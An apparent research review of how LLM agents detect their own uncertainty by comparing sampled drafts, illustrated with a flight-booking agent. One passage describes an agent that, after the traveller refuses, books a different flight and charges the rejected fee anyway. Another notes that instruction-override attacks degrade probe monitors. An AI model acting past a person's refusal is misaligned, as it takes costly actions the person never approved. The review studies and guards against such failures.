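A written description did much better than a score, which fits the paper's argument that a component needs information about the kind of risk as well as the amount. The internal data did better still, and the paper concludes that agents should pass it on. An agent that has already compared drafts could more simply pass on how much they differ. The experiment defined uncertainty by the spread of the 20 answers, so a component given that spread would have detected it perfectly. Passing on the spread would also work with models whose internal state isn't accessible, and a person could read it. The experiment measured whether the second component could detect uncertainty, not whether it then made better decisions.

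PROUR itself loses information in this way. Its question writer receives the conversation and an instruction to ask or check, but not the interpretations or actions that disagreed. It has to infer again what is unclear, and may pick a different detail. Giving it the two interpretations that are furthest apart would be an obvious improvement, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### What should a person see?

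Approval prompts in current products usually show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that such prompts show the command instead of its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. An uninformative prompt contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analysed, and the user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them.

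An agent that has compared drafts can show more than a command, because it knows what the alternatives are. For the flight change, a useful message would contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What the drafts disagree about | "Later" could mean the next departure or this evening |
| The options and their effects | F212 at 14:10 for no extra fare, or F218 at 18:40 for £35 more |
| What the agent has checked | Both flights have free seats |
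| What can be undone | The change fee is non-refundable |
| A way to reject every option | "Neither of these" |

The message should leave out details the drafts agree on, unless they affect the price or can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure, so the message should start with the important difference between the drafts.

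Who the agent should ask depends on what information is missing. The traveller can choose between an afternoon and an evening flight but probably can't interpret an unclear fare rule. The agent should ask the airline's staff about the rule and send them its text, the proposed change and the results of any checks.

Including vote counts in a message to the traveller may do more harm than good. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said one reason they trusted ChatGPT more was seeing it repeat an answer. A label such as "chosen by 3 of 5 drafts" could therefore push the traveller towards F212, even though the count only measures how often the model chose it, not whether it suits the traveller. The count is more useful to a staff member who has to judge whether the agent is right, but they may also trust it too much.

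More detail doesn't necessarily help people catch mistakes. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that breaking AI advice into parts changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct from incorrect advice. None of these studies tested messages that show competing drafts. Where possible, the agent should ask people about something they already know, such as when they want to fly, instead of asking them to check its work.

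The agent also has to receive the reply intact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that pause before an important action, show a person structured information, and resume only after recording an explicit decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can let the person approve an action or change its details. With such a system, the traveller could replace F212 with F218 directly.

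A plain "no" is riskier. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a refusal. If the traveller rejects F212 because the fee is too high, the agent might book F218 and charge the same fee. The software should record the reason for the refusal and block any booking change until the traveller has approved a specific flight.

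## When does the signal mislead?

Comparing sampled plans can mislead in two ways. The plans may all contain the same mistake, so they agree and the software lets a wrong action through. They may also differ in ways that don't affect the result, so the software stops an agent that was doing well. Shared mistakes are the more serious problem because sampling more plans from the same model may never expose them.

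### How often do runs agree on a wrong answer?

Mehta sorted the 200 HotpotQA questions by how many different action sequences ten runs produced and by whether the majority answer was right. The table shows the number of questions in each group. "Consistent" means at most two sequences, and "inconsistent" means four or more. The table omits questions with exactly three sequences, so the rows don't add up to 200.

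| Model | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 135 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 123 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 11 | 76 | 28 |

A check that counts sequences misses consistent errors, which occurred on 5.5% to 10% of all questions. It would miss almost twice as many errors from Claude as from Llama, although Claude was more accurate. Claude's majority answer was wrong on 33 questions, and its runs were consistent on 20 of them (61%). Llama's majority answer was wrong on 44 questions, and its runs were consistent on 11 of them (25%). Varied behaviour could have revealed the remaining 13 errors from Claude and 33 from Llama.

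Some of these errors came only from the strict scoring described earlier. Of the 67 consistent errors across the four models, 52 were on hard questions, and an annotator judged that about 30% of those 52 were correct answers worded differently. Removing those answers would cut the number of consistent errors by about a quarter.

Requiring more runs to agree doesn't eliminate wrong answers. When GPT-5 answered only if all five runs matched, 90.2% of its answers were right, compared with 88.1% when it answered only if all three runs matched.

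### Why can a better model leave less to detect?

As models get larger, their inconsistent errors seem to decline faster than their self-consistent ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all gave the same wrong answer, regardless of wording. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

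Semantic entropy detected the inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four of the smaller models. On the self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. It can do worse than guessing because these errors have an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary enough to have higher entropy and so look riskier than the errors.

A larger model can also be more consistent than a smaller one without being more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students on a graduate course sampled 50 answers to each of their assigned questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.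 Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Claude models. When at least 80% of answers agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make both models look worse than they are.

### Why do separate drafts share a mistake?

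Drafts from one model share its systematic errors. If the model wrongly treats a certain type of ticket as allowing free changes, a new sample will be worded differently but will probably repeat that error. The drafts also share a prompt, so an outdated timetable or a missing fare rule affects all of them.

Samples can also agree because they share a bias. Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 of the science questions and asked them again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement in the original order therefore came from a bias toward certain positions in the list. A travel-booking agent that picks from a numbered list of flights could have the same bias, and its software could test for it by shuffling the list between drafts.

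Training a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer can also reduce the variety of its answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B before and after this training, using questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions before the training and 28.5% after it. On those questions, the entropy is zero, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

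Liu traced the change by testing another model after each stage of training. The share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% after the model trained on example answers, then to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. A third model, trained with a different recipe that also included this method, reached only 0.5%, so the loss of variety isn't inevitable. Raising the temperature helps only partly. In Liu's main experiment, raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share from 62% to 38%.

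The gap between the two versions of Qwen may be exaggerated, because Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs. Base models tend to ramble, and this method can put rambling answers in different groups even when they make the same claim.

Less variation between runs is often good for users. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave more consistently from run to run. Variation fell in seven of eight tests, and the agents made more progress on their tasks in all eight. But comparing such an agent's sampled plans may reveal fewer of the mistakes it still makes.

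### What happens after a misleading tool result?

Every draft of the next action is based on the same tool results, so one false result can make them all wrong. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested this in simulated retail customer service. They replayed 53 tasks up to a point where the agent looked up an order, then replaced the result with an error message, a false order status that looked valid, or a payment method that didn't belong to the customer.

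The agent's model was Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues used its token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to choose each of 17 next actions (16 tools and a reply to the customer). They didn't need to draw samples, and they ignored the tools' arguments.

Even with true results, the model almost always gave one action nearly all the probability. The median entropy was about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), which corresponds to a probability of 99.94% for one action and 0.06% for another. Five drafts sampled from that distribution would all use the same tool 99.7% of the time.

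Entropy reflected only part of what the faults did. The wrong payment method never changed the most likely action, and where the model had been almost certain, it raised the entropy by no more than 0.002. The false order status raised the entropy sharply in a few cases, once by 1.2. But in 8 of the 20 cases where the model had been less certain before the false status, it became almost certain afterwards. By the next step, the typical effect on entropy had disappeared.

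The false status also pushed the model towards riskier actions. It changed the most likely action 15 times, counting the later steps of the tasks. Nine of those changes were to tools that alter an order or account, and none were to a tool that would check the order again. The model reacted more sensibly to an error message, which was a fault it could see. In that case, 16 of 28 changes were to tools that read the information again.

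Xu and colleagues tested one small model on one kind of task, and because they replayed fixed steps, their test doesn't show how many tasks would have failed. Other evidence also suggests that certainty after a tool result is a poor guide to correctness. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaDiana* that agents' token entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

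### When is disagreement harmless?

Drafts can disagree in ways that are harmless. Suppose two of the travel agent's drafts look up the fare rules first and three search for later flights first. The vote entropy is 0.97 bits, the same as for a 3–2 split over which of two flights to book, but the agent needs both pieces of information and can get them in either order. Disagreement is also harmless when two actions are equally good, such as booking either of two flights that suit the traveller, or when the drafts word a confirmation email differently.

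Comparing whole runs position by position exaggerates small differences between them. Abichandani and colleagues compare the first action of one run with the first action of another, then the second with the second, and so on. If one run starts with an extra look-up but the two are otherwise identical, this method compares every later action with the wrong counterpart. The tool similarity measure in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* handles this better because it counts the extra look-up as a single difference.

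Mehta's table gives a rough measure of false alarms, counted here as questions with four or more sequences but a correct majority answer. These were 7.5% of all questions for GPT-5 and 38% for Llama. If software had stopped at every question with four or more sequences, 42% of the stops for Gemini and 73% for Llama would have been false alarms. Llama would have been stopped on almost half of the questions it got right.

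These figures probably overstate harmless disagreement. The majority answer can be right even when several runs are wrong, and an agent that runs only once might have produced one of the wrong ones. The figures also describe whole runs, which can reach the same answer by many routes. Drafts of a single booking change have fewer ways to differ harmlessly.

A good equivalence rule removes differences in wording, but two different useful look-ups still count as different actions. When all the drafts only read information, the software can carry out the most common one, or several if they use few resources. It can then compare drafts again before the agent changes anything.

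### Can more varied drafts expose a shared mistake?

If drafts share a mistake because they come from the same model and prompt, changing the model or the prompt might reveal it. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested this with eight open-weight models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and other subjects. It compared each model's greedy answer with a second answer from the same model, from the same model with a different prompt, or from a model of similar size in another family. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions.

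| Source of the second answer | Repeats a wrong answer | Disagrees with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, temperature 0.8 | 54% | 6.5% |
| Same model, different prompt | 42% | 10.3% |
| Different model | 31% | 11.5% |

More variety exposed more errors but also caused more false alarms. The benefit was largest on multiple-choice science questions, where another sample from the same model repeated 77% of wrong answers and a different model repeated 41%. False alarms were worst on short factual questions, where a different model disagreed with 33% of right answers. Some of these were probably only differences in wording, because answers needed nearly identical text to count as agreeing.

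Chejarla also tested a stricter rule that accepts an answer only if both the different prompt and the different model give it too. The rule accepted 70% of answers, including 16% of the wrong ones. Since 76.4% of the original answers were right, it must have held back about 13% of the right ones. These two checks also distinguished wrong answers from right ones slightly better than nine extra samples from the same model (AUROC 0.85 against 0.84).

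#### Different prompts

A different prompt can make the answer worse. In Chejarla's experiment, accuracy on school maths fell from 94.6% to 89.9% when the prompt called for the equations first. Software should therefore use the second prompt to check the original answer, not to replace it.

Rewording the prompt also leaves many errors in place. Students in Ding's experiment wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every student who tried the question, usually two or three people. Sethi found that three rewordings gave exactly the same level of agreement as three ordinary samples on each of 60 maths answers. However, only four of those answers were wrong, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from rewording.

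#### Different models

Evidence conflicts on how often different models share errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much more overlap among 71 models answering four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random.

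Much of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right, and their models could write any answer. A greater concern is that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Two leading models may therefore be less independent than they seem.

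Disagreement can reveal errors even when models share too many of them for voting to help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among all 15 was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Stopping whenever any model disagreed would catch all other errors, but it would also stop on many right answers, since a single weak model could trigger a stop.

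An operator can choose a second model by testing how differently it writes from the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed texts from 38 models in pairs, because texts with similar patterns compress better together. On a scale where zero is the overlap expected by chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Differences in the texts' meaning were almost unrelated to shared errors. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, so choosing a model this way reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

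A second model can also help by reading the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity while it read the answer, and combined this with a similar classifier for the first model. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 with the first model's classifier alone to 0.81–0.93 with both. The method requires access to both models' internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

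Nearly all of this evidence comes from question-answering tasks. For agents' actions, Zhao and colleagues found that an unrelated model's verdict on whether an action was right had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.77. That suggests a second model can add information, but the model judged the action rather than drafting its own. Different models can also be overconfident about the same thing, as the three coding models were when they predicted that their repairs would succeed.

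#### Different readings and outside checks

Asking the model for several interpretations of the goal should help when every draft makes the same assumption about an unclear request. If all five drafts take "a later one" to mean the next departure, asking for a second interpretation might produce the evening flight. PROUR generates interpretations this way, but its tests measured only whether it chose the right response and completed tasks, not how many unanimous mistakes the extra interpretations exposed or how often an implausible one caused a needless question.

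If every draft relies on the same false tool result, varying the drafts cannot correct the error. The agent needs information from somewhere else. In the retail test, only one look-up returned a false status and the database was correct, so reading the order again would have shown the true status. If the database had been wrong, the agent would have needed another source, such as the customer.

Software can also check whether a tool result fits the conversation so far. Xu and colleagues measured how much less predictable each false result was than the true one. In 31 cases, the customer's real payment method had already appeared in the conversation, and the measure flagged the false one in 30. It didn't reliably detect a false order status, which often contradicted the conversation only when the shop's rules were taken into account. A live agent couldn't use the measure in this form because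 the agent wouldn't have the true result for comparison.

The evidence for outside checks is mostly indirect. SABER's confirmation requests are one example of such a check, since the user has information that the drafts lack. They raised success on airline tasks, but SABER never compared drafts. No experiment described here measured how many unanimous errors an outside check catches or how many false alarms it adds. A false alarm can occur when a second source is out of date and contradicts a correct action. For the travel agent, that would mean a short delay while someone finds out which source is right, which is acceptable before a booking change that the traveller can't undo.

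## What do the extra drafts cost, and can fewer be drawn?

Drafting five times at every step takes five times as many model calls as drafting once, but an agent can avoid most of the extra calls by comparing drafts only at steps that change state. A 30-step run takes 30 calls with one draft per step and 150 with five. If three steps change state, drafting five times at those and once at the other 27 takes 15 + 27 = 42 calls. If five steps change state, which is about the number SABER's analysis implies for a run of this length, the total is 50.

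The software can request one draft, then request four more only if the first is a booking change, so it doesn't have to know in advance which steps to check.

### Money and delay

The number of calls only roughly indicates the cost. All five drafts start from the same prompt, and a provider can store that prompt and charge less to reuse it. Suppose reading a token costs 1 unit, writing one costs 5, and reusing a stored one costs 0.1. With a 10,000-token prompt and 100-token drafts, the four extra drafts cost 42,000 units without storage and 6,000 with it. Storage saves a smaller share of the cost if the model reasons at length before each action. With 2,000-token drafts, the totals are 80,000 units without storage and 44,000 with it.

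Extra drafts add less delay than their number suggests, because the model can write them at the same time. Suppose a draft takes 2 seconds nine times out of ten and 10 seconds otherwise, an average of 2.8 seconds. Five drafts then take an average of 14 seconds one after another, but only 5.3 seconds in parallel, because the software waits only for the slowest. If the model writes four extra drafts in parallel after the first, three such checks would add about 14 seconds to a run that otherwise takes 84.

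### Is sampling impractical in long tasks?

Oh and colleagues argue that comparing samples takes too much computation to be feasible in long interactive tasks. Matsnev agrees, noting that computation and delay grow with the number of samples times the number of steps. Neither measured the added computation or delay, and both left sample comparison out of their experiments.

The objection is reasonable for an agent that drafts five times at every step, but much weaker for one that makes 42 calls instead of 30. Delay grows with the number of samples only if the model writes them one after another. Comparing drafts requires only their text, so it works even with models available only through a commercial interface, although Matsnev claims that sampling doesn't.

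### How TrACE draws fewer drafts

An agent can also stop drafting early when the first drafts match. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) credits this idea to Aggarwal and colleagues, who in 2023 sampled answers to a question one at a time until enough of them agreed. In April 2026, Sethi applied it to the steps of an agent with a method called TrACE:

1. The software requests two drafts of the next action at a temperature of 0.7.
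2. It ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and computes the agreement share.
3. If the share is at least 0.75, which for two drafts means that they match, it executes the action.
4. Otherwise it requests one more draft at a time until the share reaches 0.75 or the number of drafts reaches a cap. It then executes the most common action.

If the first two drafts disagree, a third can raise the share that agree to at most two-thirds, which is too low for TrACE to stop, so it always draws at least four. With a cap of four, it draws either two drafts or four.

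Sethi compared TrACE with fixed voting on 50 school maths problems and 30 simple household tasks, repeating the household tasks three times. The number after each method's name is the maximum number of drafts per step for TrACE and the exact number for fixed voting.

| Method | Maths, correct | Maths, calls per problem | Household, success | Household, calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 78% | 1.0 | 36.7% | 5.9 |
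| Fixed vote, 4 | 82% | 4.0 | 36.7% | 24.7 |
| TrACE, 4 | 82% | 2.7 | 36.7% | 15.1 |
| Fixed vote, 8 | 84% | 8.0 | 36.7% | 46.9 |
| TrACE, 8 | 84% | 3.6 | 36.7% | 16.3 |

TrACE matched the accuracy of fixed voting with 33% to 65% fewer calls. But on the household tasks, no method beat a single draft, so even the extra calls TrACE did make did not help. On maths, the gain over a single draft was two or three problems out of 50, which could be due to chance. The model was also small, with 3 billion parameters.

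Sethi later tested a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 60 household tasks. A single draft per step completed 86.7% of them with 6.3 calls per task. A fixed vote over four drafts completed 91.7% with 25.3 calls, and TrACE with a cap of four completed 93.3% with 13.9. TrACE completed only four more tasks than a single draft did, and each method attempted each task once, so this is weak evidence that TrACE helps.

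Running all 60 tasks cost 1.7 cents in total with TrACE and 0.8 cents with a single draft. Each call used only about 180 tokens, though, so an agent with long tool descriptions and a long history would cost much more to run.

TrACE saves calls but not necessarily time. An agent using a fixed vote can request all its drafts at once, while one using TrACE has to check the first two before deciding whether to request a third.

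### Are two matching drafts enough?

Two matching drafts are weak evidence for an irreversible action. By the same calculation as for five drafts, the model could still choose something else up to 78% of the time, at 95% confidence. If the travel agent's model chooses F212 60% of the time, F218 20% and a question to the traveller 20%, two drafts match 44% of the time, and when they match, TrACE acts without drawing more.

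In Sethi's later test, TrACE also attempted 60 maths problems and made exactly two calls for each. The two drafts therefore matched every time, including on the three problems it got wrong.

TrACE also never asks for help. If the drafts still disagree when it reaches the cap, it executes the most common action, which is reasonable for moving around a simulated house but not for an expensive booking change. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a safer rule for a system that sorts messages by risk. The system also draws samples adaptively, but passes the case to a more specialised reviewer if the samples run out before one label is clearly ahead.

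If any disagreement is enough to pause the agent before a booking change, the software could reverse TrACE's stopping rule and stop drawing drafts at the first mismatch. It would draw all five only if the first four matched. With the probabilities above, this rule would draw 2.8 drafts on average and detect the disagreement 92% of the time, compared with 56% for two drafts. It adds delay because the software has to request the drafts one at a time.

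### Drafting again only at uncertain steps

Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, used uncertainty to decide when to draw extra drafts. On programming tasks, they found that the entropy of the agent's choice of tool was low at most steps, such as reading or editing a file, and high at a few. Their method draws four drafts at the high-entropy steps and uses a small judge model to rank them.

This method used about 28% fewer tokens than repeating whole runs to produce the same number of candidate repairs. With GLM-4.6 and eight candidates, it solved 74.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.4% for repeated runs followed by the same final selection stage, which tests the candidates. A single run solved 65.8%, so part of the total gain came from that selection stage. Repeating whole runs takes a lot of computation, and even with the 28% saving, the method uses far more than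 a single run.

### How many checks does a task need?

Li and colleagues varied how many uncertainty checks PROUR could make in a customer-service task. Each check takes 30 model calls. Once the agent reached the limit, it continued without checks.

| Maximum checks per task | Average success | Steps per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% | 22.1 | 515 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 16.3 | 458 |
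| 4 | 25.8% | 14.9 | 481 |
| 8 | 27.2% | 16.4 | 538 |
| 16 | 29.4% | 20.4 | 559 |
| 32 | 28.2% | 21.7 | 669 |
| No limit | 28.2% | 21.3 | 697 |

Success rose from 18.4% with one check to 29.4% with 16, then fell by one point with more checks. Li and colleagues suggest that later checks mostly add redundant information, but a drop that small could be due to chance. The agent alone succeeded 17.4% of the time. Four checks achieved about 70% of the largest gain over that baseline, with at most 120 extra calls instead of the 480 for 16 checks.

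Delay grew much more slowly than the limit on checks. Raising that limit from one to 16 added 44 seconds per task, partly because timely questions shortened the runs.

Spacing out the checks worked less well. Checking every second step kept success at 27.3% but saved no time, because the runs became longer. Checking every fourth step lowered success to 23.0%, and every eighth step to 19.6%.

PROUR used its allowance on the earliest steps, so these results don't show how well an agent would do if it saved its checks for state-changing actions, as in the 42-call example. PROUR's checks also find missing information well before the agent is ready to change anything, and an agent that checks only the final booking change would lose that benefit.

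### Can one draft reveal the same uncertainty?

Several methods try to estimate uncertainty from fewer drafts, sometimes only one. They need different kinds of access to the model, and some need labelled examples to train on. Like comparing drafts, they all need past cases to set a threshold.

| Method | Extra text at each check | Access needed | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing five drafts | Four drafts | Text | None |
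| Token probabilities | None | Token probabilities | None |
| Probe of internal states | None | Internal states | Right and wrong calls |
| "I Don't Know" filter | One to four drafts | Text, but token probabilities help | Right and wrong calls |
| Training the model's confidence | A short score | Ability to retrain the model | Questions with known answers |

**Token probabilities** are the simplest substitute for extra drafts. They can show uncertainty in the first draft even when five drafts would match. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* adds that they could in principle reveal an error repeated across drafts, if the model assigns its output a low probability.

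*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared signals on the same tool calls in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The table gives each signal's AUROC for detecting a wrong call under normal conditions.

| Model | Token entropy, one draft | Agreement, four drafts | Probe, one draft |
|---|---|---|---|
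| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Token entropy was the best of the three signals for every model. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the probability of a single call was slightly more useful than disagreement among ten. An operator of small open-weight models may therefore get a better warning from one draft than from several.

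Token probabilities can't help when the agent should have called a tool but didn't, because there is no call to score. Bhandari and Lingthep had to leave such cases out of the comparison. The probabilities may also overstate certainty when a model reasons in writing first. Once the model has settled on F212 in its reasoning, the flight number can have a probability close to 1, even though the model might have settled on F218 in a fresh draft.

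**Probes** are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether its output is wrong. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on tool calls from 18 open-weight models, leaving out those with low accuracy. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and they worked better on the largest models. They could detect a plausible but wrong argument, such as the wrong flight number, and many also detected types of error missing from their training data.

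The probes in Bhandari and Lingthep's test did worse, perhaps because they read the model's state before it wrote the call, while those of Yeats and colleagues read it afterwards. Bhandari and Lingthep's tasks also had several steps, whereas Yeats and colleagues used short, self-contained requests. Probes can also fail when conditions change. When an attack tried to override the agent's instructions, the AUROC of the Qwen2.5-14B probe fell to 0.43, while agreement among drafts had an AUROC of 0.73. Lin and colleagues note that probes take little enough compute to run at every step, but they found no test of whether a probe trained on ordinary questions works for agents.

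*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, compared a probe with agreement among three samples, mostly on calls to calculators. Sampling did better overall, with a higher F1 for two of the three models. It almost never flagged a correct call, but it missed 21% of the wrong calls from GPT-OSS-20B and 55% of those from Qwen-7B.

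A probe can also learn to predict disagreement itself. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Kossen and colleagues that estimates semantic entropy from one pass through the model, avoiding the five- to tenfold increase in computation from repeated sampling. Since such a probe predicts disagreement, it would presumably also miss errors that all the samples share.

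### The "I Don't Know" filter

*The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) still uses sampling but tries to get more information from a few samples. Its software requests the same function call two to five times and measures how much the results vary. It then uses a trained classifier to either let the call through or replace it with "I don't know".

The agent's score is the number of right calls minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of requests. Holding back counts as zero. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average score over eight sets of requests was 0.36 without the filter, 0.43 when the filter used only the text of the calls, and 0.48 when it also used token probabilities. Adding internal states gave no further improvement on average.

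Like other comparisons of drafts, the filter can count differences in formatting as uncertainty and miss errors that all the drafts share. In one case, all five calls treated a list of decimal numbers as whole numbers.

The scoring is too lenient for actions that can do a lot of harm. A right call earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so acting raises the expected score whenever the call is more likely to be right than wrong. This allows a risk of error of up to 50%, whereas the cost rule set the limit at 1% for the booking change that does 200 units of harm. Broecker and colleagues say users can change the penalty.

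### Training a model to hold back

The sampling can be done during training, before the agent is in use. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. Training raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the entropy of its first token.

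But the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The version Cacioli planned in advance failed because it trained only on questions where the most common answer was right, which gave the model almost no examples of low confidence. Cacioli revised it after that failure to produce the successful version. Before this training, a probe of the same model had reached an AUROC of 0.81 without affecting its answers.

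*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trains a model, without known answers, to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions where its own answer had the lowest average token probability. Both experiments tested question answering, so they don't show whether a model can learn to hold back a tool call when its drafts would differ.

### Do released agents compare their drafts?

There is little evidence on released products. When presenting TrACE, Sethi knew of no deployed agent that varied its amount of sampling from step to step; each drew either one draft or a fixed larger number. This was a remark in a research paper, not a survey of products, and it doesn't establish whether any agent that draws several drafts pauses when they disagree. A provider could compare drafts on its own servers without showing them to the user, so an operator who wants to rely on this check would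 need to ask the provider about it or build it into the software that executes the tool calls.
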